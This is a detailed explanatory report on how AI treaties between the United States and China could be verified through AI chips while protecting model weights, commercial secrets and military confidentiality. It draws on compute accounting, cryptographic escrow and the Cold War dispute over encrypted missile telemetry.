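# Protecting model secrets and military confidentiality in the hardware verification of AI treaties

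## What an AI treaty would check and which secrets are at stake

Hardware verification of an AI treaty means using the chips that run AI to check whether a state is keeping to the limits it has accepted on AI development. Chips are an obvious thing to check because nobody can build an advanced AI system without large numbers of them. But companies also keep their most valuable trade secrets on those chips, and armed forces and intelligence services run confidential work on them. A government that opens its data centres to foreign checks will want to show whether it is complying without revealing anything else.

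### Chips, training and the counting of operations

An AI system needs data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and compute, which means both the hardware that does the calculations and the amount of calculation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) divides a model's life into training, fine-tuning and inference. In training, computers create the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training material well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Fine-tuning shapes the model's behaviour, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

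AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers count their work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and can estimate the total for a training run from either the model or the hardware. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 34 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the duration of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, could plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, ten thousand chips would need about 290 days, and thirty thousand a little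 over three months.

An AI treaty would therefore check the physical footprint of large AI runs. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, and satellites reliably find data centres above that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms cannot be tracked in the same way, because anyone who has them can copy them.

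The number of operations used to train a model is also a rough guide to what it can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". But better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a training run under a fixed limit may eventually produce a model that would need a run above that limit today.

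### The running example

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on strategy and defence, describes a reference case demanding enough to expose the difficulties. In it, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeds a set amount of computation, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount. The article does not specify the amount, so the examples below use 10^26 operations and call any larger run a threshold run.

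National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found signs of a breach, it could ask for managed access. In this kind of inspection, the inspected side may cover or remove sensitive items but must show in some other way that it is complying.

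Under this bargain, both sides may keep building larger models, but each gives up the chance to surprise the other. It appeals to governments that don't expect a small lead to last. A government in the lead that believed its advantage would be decisive would have little reason to sign. The article assumes that both sides want advance warning, without claiming to show that they do.

The US and Chinese governments have announced nothing so specific. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes official sentences about exchanging views on risks and benefits, which include neither a limit on computation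 nor a means of checking one. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) notes that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. Days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

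The host is the state or company whose chips are checked and whose secrets are at risk. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that wants assurance that the host complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the host the "Prover", a term from computer security. Under a bilateral treaty, each government is both host and verifier, and private laboratories on its territory are also hosts. The verifier should treat the host as a covert adversary, the cryptographic term for a party that will cheat if it thinks it can avoid being caught. The host has equal reason to expect the verifier to learn whatever the procedure allows.

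### What a check could expose

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. Harack and colleagues wrote that creating the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, while making small changes to a large model that was already public cost only thousands. A rival company or government that stole a set of weights would avoid the expense of creating the model, and could remove any safeguards the developer had added by fine-tuning it further.

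A competitor might gain even more from the architecture and training methods, which include the network's layout, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and that algorithm's settings. It could use them to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model. Such a leak would also damage the treaty, because a state that learned a more efficient method could train a more capable model while staying below 10^26 operations.

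The data at stake includes training data and the prompts and answers that pass through a model in use. Rival developers would want the training data. Prompts and answers would interest a foreign intelligence service more, since businesses and public officials put their unsolved problems into these systems. Even a treaty that covers only training could expose user data, because the same cluster may both train and run models, and developers can train new models on records of how people used the old ones. Baker and colleagues say a check must protect the privacy of individuals in the data sets as well as corporate and state secrets.

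The size and timing of projects are harder to keep secret because the treaty deliberately discloses part of this information. The verifier is supposed to learn that a threshold run is coming, but not how often a laboratory experiments or when its next product will be ready. War on the Rocks warns that a series of quite general reports could reveal a laboratory's rhythm of experiments, and that a rival could compare them with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications. This is collateral inference, which means deducing more than compliance by combining permitted reports with other knowledge. Even the total number of operations can help, because a verifier that also knows the number of weights can work out the amount of training text using the rule of thumb above. A competing laboratory could use such knowledge to time its own releases, and a defence ministry could use it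 to estimate how fast the other side can mobilise computing power. Both could also store the reports and analyse them later with better tools.

The same cluster can serve a commercial product and a classified programme, so verification could expose military and intelligence uses. Records of utilisation or network traffic that show whether a training run stayed below the limit may also show an adversary which facilities support national-security work. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), verifying military systems would require the parties to agree on which components, such as weights, code, training data and logs, they may share for inspection.

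The last secret at stake is the location and readiness of the chips themselves. A military planner could use a list of sites to choose targets, and someone preparing a cyberattack could use it even short of war. Records of outages would show how reliable a country's computing base is. Baker and colleagues regard such information as less sensitive than anything about the computations, and recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues, however, expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist revealing all their positions, and look for ways to monitor hardware whose location stays hidden. The two views fit different chips. A large commercial data centre is visible from above, so its address is hardly worth keeping secret. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for a small military cluster inside an ordinary building,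 which is harder to spot.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. By "large-scale" they mean what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. If both checks succeed, every large-scale use complies.

A declared use can break the treaty if the declaration is false or the declared activity is forbidden. In the running example, a laboratory might report 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that took twice as many, or it might openly report a threshold run that it had already finished without monitoring. Undeclared uses are unreported jobs on a cluster the verifier knows about, or any work on a cluster it does not.

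The following sections deal with declared uses. Confidentiality is hardest to protect there, since the verifier has to establish a fact about a computation whose details the host wants to keep secret. Unreported jobs on a known cluster are a related problem, because an instrument that accounts for all of a cluster's working time can also help detect them. Finding hidden clusters depends largely on satellites, supply-chain records, informants and intelligence agencies.

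Successfully verifying declared uses would therefore not be enough to make a treaty safe to sign. A host that means to cheat will pick the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the treaty is about as strong as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden capacity is the first check to fail. They cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million surely belong to small, law-abiding firms, but one per cent of them, or 45,000 chips, could complete a 10^26 run in about two months at the working rate assumed earlier.

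A host could also split a violation between declared and hidden clusters. It might run 6 × 10^25 operations on a declared cluster under a false description and another 6 × 10^25 on a hidden one. Each part is below the treaty's limit of 10^26, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a lower threshold to each check, for instance half the treaty's limit. With a threshold of 5 × 10^25, either part of this run would count as a violation, and two parts that were both below the threshold could not add up to 10^26. A similar problem arises if developers can train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume as a precaution. The verifier must then find out whether jobs at different sites, perhaps months apart, belong to the same model.

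### Proof between parties that do not trust each other

Ordinary cryptography supplies much of what a host needs to make a claim without opening its files. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file that matches. If a laboratory hands over a hash of its weights every evening, the verifier cannot read the weights, but the laboratory cannot swap in a different file later without detection. (For something easy to guess, such as the number of chips in a building, a verifier could hash every likely value and compare, so the host first mixes in a secret random number.)

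A digital signature is a string that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly that message. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software it is running and in what state, using a key inside the chip that even the chip's owner cannot read if the protection holds.

Hashes, signatures and attestation do not prove that a declaration is true. A forged log still has a valid hash, and a signature shows which key signed a message but not whether the message is accurate. Attestation gives stronger evidence, but only as long as nobody has extracted the key or altered the chip. The chip sits in the host's building, where a state's best engineers can work on it for months.

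The central difficulty is that the host must be sure that only the verdict, "compliant" or "not compliant", gets out, while the verifier must be sure that the verdict is true. The verifier has to suspect that measuring equipment supplied by the host is rigged to report compliance, and the host has to suspect that equipment supplied by the verifier contains a hidden transmitter. Beijing would have similar doubts about a chip designed by Nvidia, and Washington about one designed by Huawei. Looking inside the chip would not resolve these doubts because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can inspect the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps code and data unreadable to a machine's owner during processing, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every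 state-level attack.

War on the Rocks says the engineering task is to "separate the compliance signal from the secret", and that the host should be able to check for itself what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. The article calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can build a system that does this against a determined state. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about verification through hardware. The most optimistic expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

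## Choosing the least information that still proves compliance

Before anyone designs a device to compute a verdict, the parties must agree on what it will check and what, if anything, the host will report besides the verdict. The aim is to disclose only the quantities needed to judge compliance. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same choice when they argued over which missile-test data each side needed.

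*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as an arrangement that enforces prior rules about who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. One obstacle is what the paper calls the bundling problem. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove her age also shows everything else on the card, and she can't cut out the date of birth because the doorman trusts it only as part of the card. The total in a training log is likewise credible because of the thousands of lines around it, which contain the secrets.

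Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, all of which apply to a check on AI chips. Input privacy means a device can process the host's logs without anyone reading them. Output privacy means the verifier cannot infer the logs from the result. Input verification assures the verifier that the logs came from the host's real chips. Output verification assures the verifier that the device did the right calculation. Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement, for instance by moving the threshold. The choice of what to report mostly concerns output privacy and flow governance.

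### What each quantity can prove

| Quantity | Rule it can check | What it misses | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A cap on chips, or a ban on moving them | What the chips are doing | The size of a state's computing base and, with addresses, its location |
| Chip-hours | That declared jobs account for nearly all working time | The speed of the work and its purpose | Spare capacity, busy periods and outages |
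| Total operations per run | A limit such as 10^26 | Better algorithms, and help from older models | A rough idea of model size and amount of training text |
| Training share of use | A rule that a cluster may only run finished models | Absolute size | The balance between research and sales |
| Hash of the weights | That the model in use is the one the host declared | How the host made the model and what it can do | When the model changes, and otherwise almost nothing |
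| Evaluation results | A limit on dangerous capabilities | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Bare verdict | Any rule that the parties can turn into a calculation | The reason for a failure | One yes or no, and its date |

Chip counts are the easiest to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could instead prove where they are by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from the server. That method might disclose only a general location.

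Counting chip-hours reveals more about how chips are used. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the host keeps a register of jobs, and the verifier confirms enough of it to conclude that too few hours remain for a violation. At the working speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Thirty thousand chips supply 263 million in a year, so the host would have to account for roughly three-quarters of those hours. A cautious verifier would allow for better software and assume the H100's peak speed, which is nearly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The run would then take only 28 million chip-hours, and the host would have to account for almost nine-tenths of the total. In either case the verifier only needs to know that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation, so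 the register can stay with the host if both sides trust whatever checks it.

Total operations match the rule in the running example directly, but the treaty must say what to count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count fine-tuning and the production of unpublished synthetic training data, and may leave out testing and failed experiments. If the new model learns from an older model's answers, they may also leave out the operations that trained the older one. That exclusion would be risky in a treaty, because a state could pass on the abilities of a huge model it had trained before the treaty took effect to a new model whose own total stayed low.

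The share of a cluster used for training is weak evidence of compliance unless the verifier also knows the cluster's size. Ten per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, for example, is 10,000 chips, enough to complete a training run at the compute threshold within a year.

The remaining quantities concern particular models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of narrow claims a verifier might check: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model in use passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. A hash of the weights can link a test to the model in use, but the test may be poor. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so a verifier may still learn little from a genuine result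 about what a model can do.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects total operations and the training share as too coarse for ambitious rules, such as a list of approved models or forbidden uses. It proposes that equipment in the data centre record enough to identify every pass through a model, while the verifier receives only signed hashes of the records. This objection holds for those rules but is weaker for the running example, where the treaty limits the number of operations itself. Even there, something has to check detailed records to establish that the reported number is true. A treaty can therefore combine thorough recording with a very short report.

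### What a single total reveals

Suppose a host reports that a run took 5 × 10^26 operations, and nothing else. The earlier rule of thumb, written as C = 6ND, links the total C to the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. One equation cannot settle two unknowns, but a rule of thumb from 2022 supplies another. Developers who want the best model for a given number of operations should use about twenty tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Together the two rules give C = 120N². The verifier can then calculate:

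N = √(5 × 10^26 / 120) ≈ 2 × 10^12 weights

D = 20N ≈ 4 × 10^13 tokens

So one number has yielded an estimate of two trillion weights and forty trillion tokens.

The estimate is much less reliable today because developers often train smaller models, which cost less to run, on far more text. The European Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per weight. Its training took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, from which the 2022 rule would give an estimate of 33 billion weights, about 55 times the actual number.

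Mixture-of-experts models weaken the inference further. Such a model contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula includes only the weights each token uses. A model with two trillion active weights could have ten trillion or thirty trillion weights in total.

Reinforcement learning adds another unknown. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing a token in this practice takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training on a token of text, and the total does not show how the host divided its computation between the two. If two-fifths of the 5 × 10^26 operations went into practice, the estimate falls to 1.6 trillion weights and 32 trillion tokens. Complex architectures also make the total harder to estimate, according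 to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

This gives the host only limited protection. A product's speed and price offer clues to the number of active weights, which removes one of the unknowns. A series of totals from the same laboratory also shows how fast its projects are growing, even if every estimate of model size is wrong.

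### Counting disclosure in bits

One way to compare reports is to count the different messages a host could send. A report with m possible values reveals at most log2(m) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A total with three significant digits can take 900 values within each order of magnitude (from 1.00 to 9.99, for example), so it can take 3,600 values over four orders of magnitude.

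| Report | Possible values | Maximum disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Order of magnitude of the total | 4 | 2 bits |
| Total to two digits | 360 | 8.5 bits |
| Total to three digits | 3,600 | 11.8 bits |
| Twelve monthly verdicts | 4,096 | 12 bits |

A year of verdicts can thus carry as much information as one three-digit total, but it would usually carry far less, because the maximum applies only when every message is equally likely. If both sides expect "compliant" 99 times out of 100, each verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, and a year of independent verdicts carries about one bit.

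The timing of a report can also reveal information. If a verdict may arrive on any day of the year, the choice of day can carry another 8.5 bits, much more than the verdict itself.

Counting bits doesn't measure how valuable the information is. A general could learn from a single bit whether a certain cluster is working on a weapon. The count can also far overstate what a hash reveals. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, but nobody can feasibly learn anything about the file from it if the host has mixed in a secret random number. The calculation also leaves out covert channels, through which a rigged device could hide extra information in a permitted message.

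### Searching with a movable threshold

Limiting each verdict to one bit gives little protection if the verifier can reset the threshold and ask again about the same run. Suppose a run used 5 × 10^26 operations and the verifier knows only that the total lies between 10^23 and 10^27. It first tests 10^25, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and learns that the total is higher. The next three verdicts show that the total is above 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^26 but below 5.6 × 10^26, and three more place it between 4.9 and 5.2 × 10^26. Each verdict halves the remaining range on the logarithmic scale, so after twelve the verifier knows the total about as precisely as if the host had reported it to three significant digits.

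A treaty cannot prevent this by fixing the threshold permanently, because algorithms keep improving. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the EU's thresholds to keep them effective. A treaty could allow such reviews if it permitted only one verdict per run and applied each new threshold only to runs that start after the change. Some information would still leak, because a laboratory whose successive runs are similar in size would reveal a little more with each revision. Both sides should therefore have to consent to any change, a requirement that falls under what Trask and colleagues call flow governance.

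### When harmless reports combine

The bits calculation measures how much information a report can add, but not what a verifier can infer from it. Suppose a host reports a run of 10^26 operations, and electricity records show that its 10,000 H100s worked for 200 days. Dividing the total by the chips' working time gives 5.8 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, 45 per cent above the speed assumed earlier. The verifier now knows that the laboratory's training software is unusually efficient, a secret that neither source contains on its own.

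Observers can also use the timing of reports to infer things unrelated to compliance. If chips send an attestation at the start and end of every job, a burst of short jobs followed by a long one suggests that a laboratory has finished its trials and begun the main run. After several such cycles, a competitor could predict the next. A fall from 30,000 reporting chips to 24,000 shows that something failed, and the time until the missing 6,000 return shows how quickly the host can repair it.

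The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, shows how one precise figure can undo the blurring of another. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can obtain the total number of operations used in training to at least two digits, while national authorities get only its order of magnitude. But national authorities can also obtain the energy used in training to at least two digits. At the H100's usual power draw and working speed, one megawatt-hour supports about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, so a reported 69,000 megawatt-hours would suggest a total of about 10^26. Differences between chips and software could make this estimate wrong by a factor of two or more, but it would still be much more informative than the order of magnitude.

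### Coarser, later and more regular reports

The simplest remedy is for the host to report a range, or band, instead of an exact figure. The form does this with eight bands for the number of weights and four for training time. Treaty drafters should place the edge of a band at the treaty's threshold, since otherwise the same band could contain both a permitted run and a forbidden one. They should also choose the bands together, so that one quantity does not reveal another.

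Delaying disclosure protects secrets that lose their value quickly. A competitor gains little from learning that a laboratory was short of chips last spring. But the running example is meant to provide advance warning, so notice of a threshold run cannot wait. A host could disclose only the quarter in which the run will start, and supply any further details a year later.

Aggregation means reporting one figure for several clusters or companies, which hides how much each contributed. It works badly if one laboratory owns most of the chips, or if the membership of the group changes. If a country reports 200,000 chips in use one month and 170,000 the next, and everyone knows that one site closed in between, the difference reveals the size of that site. Aggregation can also hide a violation, because a national total of 8 × 10^26 operations could come from one run over the treaty's limit or from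 sixteen runs at half of it. It is safer to check each run separately and then combine the verdicts, so that the verifier learns only whether all of them passed.

If every cluster sends its verdict on a fixed date each month, whether or not anything happened, the timing reveals nothing. A missing report or a failed check still reveals something. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatched hash may come from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. It proposes that the parties agree beforehand on successive stages of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of error or malice. The host has to disclose more each time an innocent fault triggers those stages, so keeping false alarms rare protects secrets as well as diplomatic relations.

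### Sealed declarations opened step by step

Some agreements need a complete declaration at the start, because a host that declares its sites one at a time can adapt each declaration to what the verifier has already discovered. Yet a complete list of military sites becomes a target list if relations break down. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) offers a solution, with North Korea's nuclear programme as its example. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had applied the idea to warhead stocks.

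The declaring state lays a grid over its map, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, or 151,200 points for North Korea. For each point it records what is there, or that nothing is, adds a secret random number and hashes the two together. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains after 18 rounds. At first the state publishes only this last hash, which fits on a slip of paper and commits the state to every record on the map.

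The state can later open one record by handing over its text, its random number and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the published one. The verifier repeats the calculation, and a match proves the record was in the original declaration. The verifier learns nothing about the other points, because the random numbers keep it from testing guesses against their hashes. A record may also have layers, so that a state can disclose the type of site first and the number of warheads only before an inspection.

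The verifier can test whether the declaration is complete by naming a site where it suspects forbidden activity. The state must then either prove that the declaration includes the site or accept a special inspection there. Because the state cannot know which sites the verifier will name, it has good reason to declare everything from the start.

An AI treaty could use the same method for time as well as place. A host could seal a record of each week's jobs on each declared cluster, and the verifier could later have some of the records opened. Suppose a cluster of thirty thousand chips secretly spent 14 weeks of a year on a threshold run, and the host falsified the records for those weeks. If the verifier has ten of the year's weekly records opened at random, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is false. The host could open the records inside a sealed environment that releases only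 a verdict. A public random number generator could choose the weeks, so neither side would need to. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using such a generator in a scheme where a state would use sealed declarations and satellite images to show that randomly selected missile silos are empty.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) turns the single declaration into a continuing record. Each warhead has a chain of sealed entries, one for every event such as a move or an inspection, and a state cannot alter an old entry without breaking the chain. Every entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the change obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the change. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and remains secure as long as one of them does, so neither government has to trust the other's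 cryptography. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The main weakness of a sealed declaration is that it may have been false from the start. Inspectors at a missile base can compare the declaration with the missiles there, but a finished training run leaves little behind except files that the host controls. Perry's system relies on each country's own warhead database. The argument is that states keep these databases accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and maintaining a false second database would be costly. This argument is less convincing for AI. Companies need accurate job records for billing and planning, but a false record endangers nobody, and software can produce millions of them.

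### What the EU and the treaty proposals require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, much like the advance declaration in the running example. Erben and colleagues propose requiring the notification when a developer commits resources to that run. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose AI, according to its *General FAQ*.

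The notification gives the total to two digits, but the guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. Only about fifteen non-overlapping ranges of that width fit into four orders of magnitude, so the notification gives roughly 4 bits of information about the true total, instead of the 8.5 bits that two exact digits could give.

The AI Office can request much more. The *Model Documentation Form* covers the number of weights, the amount of training data, the operations, chip-days and energy used, and descriptions of the main design choices. A regulator with this information does not need rules of thumb to estimate a model's size. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) limits requests to information the authorities need for their tasks, and the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets. Developers who want to contest their classification have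 an incentive to volunteer even more, because they must show that their model lacks the most advanced capabilities.

Such a file would be hard to entrust to a joint US–Chinese secretariat. The underlying difficulty is what Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Whoever receives information can use it as they like, constrained only by any later punishment. A company that suspects the AI Office of misusing its secrets can go to court, but a state has no comparable remedy against a rival.

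The treaty proposals therefore rely on more evidence and less disclosure than European regulation does. In Europe the developer writes a long account, and the regulator takes much of it on trust unless it investigates. *A system overview* would have equipment record nearly everything on a cluster but release little beyond hashes and agreed results. In the running example, the verifier would need only early notice of each threshold run, an inventory of covered chips, a sealed record of their use and a verdict issued on fixed dates. The host could keep the exact total of each run to itself, provided both sides trust the device that compares it with the threshold.

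## The dispute over encrypted missile telemetry, from SALT to New START

American and Soviet negotiators spent nearly two decades trying to settle which data from a missile test the other side needed rather than merely wanted. In 1979 they agreed on a general rule, then argued for years about what it meant. In 1991 they replaced it with a list of specific quantities and instructions for reading them.

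### What a test missile radios home

Engineers rarely recover a test missile intact, so instruments on board measure its performance and radio the results back during the flight. This broadcast is called telemetry. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet, lists acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times as typical measurements. Anyone with a good antenna in the right place can also record the signal. According to Bernard's *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the United States installed a collection system on Shemya Island, Alaska, in the late 1960s to intercept telemetry from Soviet missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Analysts then had to work out which channel carried which measurement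 and how the missile's designers had coded it.

Of the facts they sought, a missile's throw-weight and the number of warheads it could release mattered especially for arms control. SALT II, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any devices for getting past missile defences.

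A simplified example shows how analysts can calculate throw-weight from telemetry. Suppose the last stage has steady thrust and its acceleration, ignoring gravity, doubles from 30 to 60 metres per second squared in 50 seconds. Its mass must have halved, so the remaining mass equals the mass of the fuel burned. If another telemetry channel shows that the engine burned 100 kilograms a second, the remaining mass is 5,000 kilograms. Subtracting 1,500 kilograms for the empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 3,500 kilograms. Without the fuel-flow data, the analyst would know only that the mass had halved, and a ten per cent error in the fuel flow would shift the throw-weight by 500 kilograms. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), published in Aviation Week, cites an American official as saying that the missile's range, throw-weight and launch weight would be hard to determine if encryption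 hid the fuel-flow data.

The same telemetry also contains signs of warhead releases. The bus, the mechanism that releases the re-entry vehicles, manoeuvres before each release. A 3,500-kilogram bus that drops a 350-kilogram vehicle becomes a tenth lighter, so under the same thrust its acceleration rises by a ninth. SALT II counted the manoeuvres even when no vehicle was released, which kept a state from rehearsing the release of more warheads than the treaty allowed.

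### SALT I and the coded SS-18 tests

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972. For verification, it relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, antennas and other remote sensors. Article V, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids each side to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by "deliberate concealment measures". The article does not mention telemetry. Bernard suspects that the drafters left "national technical means" vague on purpose, because a precise definition would have described each side's sensors to the other.

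A state could keep its telemetry private by encrypting the broadcast. It could also record the data on board the missile and recover the tape afterwards, which negotiators called encapsulation. In 1977 the White House committee that prepared the American position decided to seek a ban on both, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to propose the ban to Moscow at that point.

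On 29 July 1978 the Soviet Union tested an SS-18, its largest missile, and encrypted much of the telemetry. American negotiators pressed for a ban on encryption that autumn and failed, as Burt reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). They then worked on a compromise to permit encryption except where it impeded verification. On 21 December, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating the wording with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 and again encrypted the telemetry.

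The next day Vance told Washington that Gromyko accepted the compromise as an obligation, and that the two countries' joint commission could consider disputes about it. But Gromyko had not acknowledged that hiding telemetry could impede verification, or directly withdrawn an earlier Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it, Vance wrote in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978). On 23 December Vance told Gromyko that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict my statement", according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), and the American belief that Moscow had accepted the point was based, at that stage, on his silence.

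Washington tried to remove the doubt in January 1979 by telling Moscow that the December test was an example of what the new rule would forbid. Moscow had not replied by the end of the month, Burt wrote, and American officials were divided. Some accused Turner of exaggerating how much the data mattered.

In April the Soviet Union coded data from another SS-18 flight. A conservative journalist, John Lofton, said that 29 of the 31 radio channels had been in code. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, Washington Post, 1979) reports that senior officials played the matter down. They said that all these tests involved a single large warhead for an existing missile, and that the coded data came only from the re-entry vehicle. The United States, they said, cared only about data from new or modified missiles, for which Moscow had just accepted a ban on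 encoding. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how anyone could be sure the missile was an old one if the data that would show this were in code. His question had some merit, though the officials answered that American sensors could recognise a familiar missile even when part of its telemetry was encrypted. Their answer is harder to reconcile with the January warning, which had used the same kind of test as its model of a violation, and Washington had evidently not decided which data it needed.

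### The missing definition in SALT II

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. Article XV repeats the ban on deliberate concealment, and an attached understanding applies it to telemetry. Each side may transmit its test data as it likes, including in encrypted form, but may not engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

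In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator who opposed the treaty called this a "Catch 22". He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then made the promise meaningless by refusing to put what Washington wanted into those provisions. He overstated the case, because SALT II limited the throw-weight of some missiles and the number of re-entry vehicles they could carry, so data on those points plainly mattered. But the treaty did not name the measurements needed to work out either one, and the parties could disagree about whether fuel flow, for example, was among them.

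Encryption also hides whether the data is relevant to the treaty. Robinson's official said that the Soviets used a one-time code, which is all but impossible to break, and asked how the United States could be certain that none of the coded data bore on the treaty. The Soviets had a reasonable case for hiding some data, such as the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. But an outsider could not tell an encrypted accuracy channel from an encrypted fuel-flow channel.

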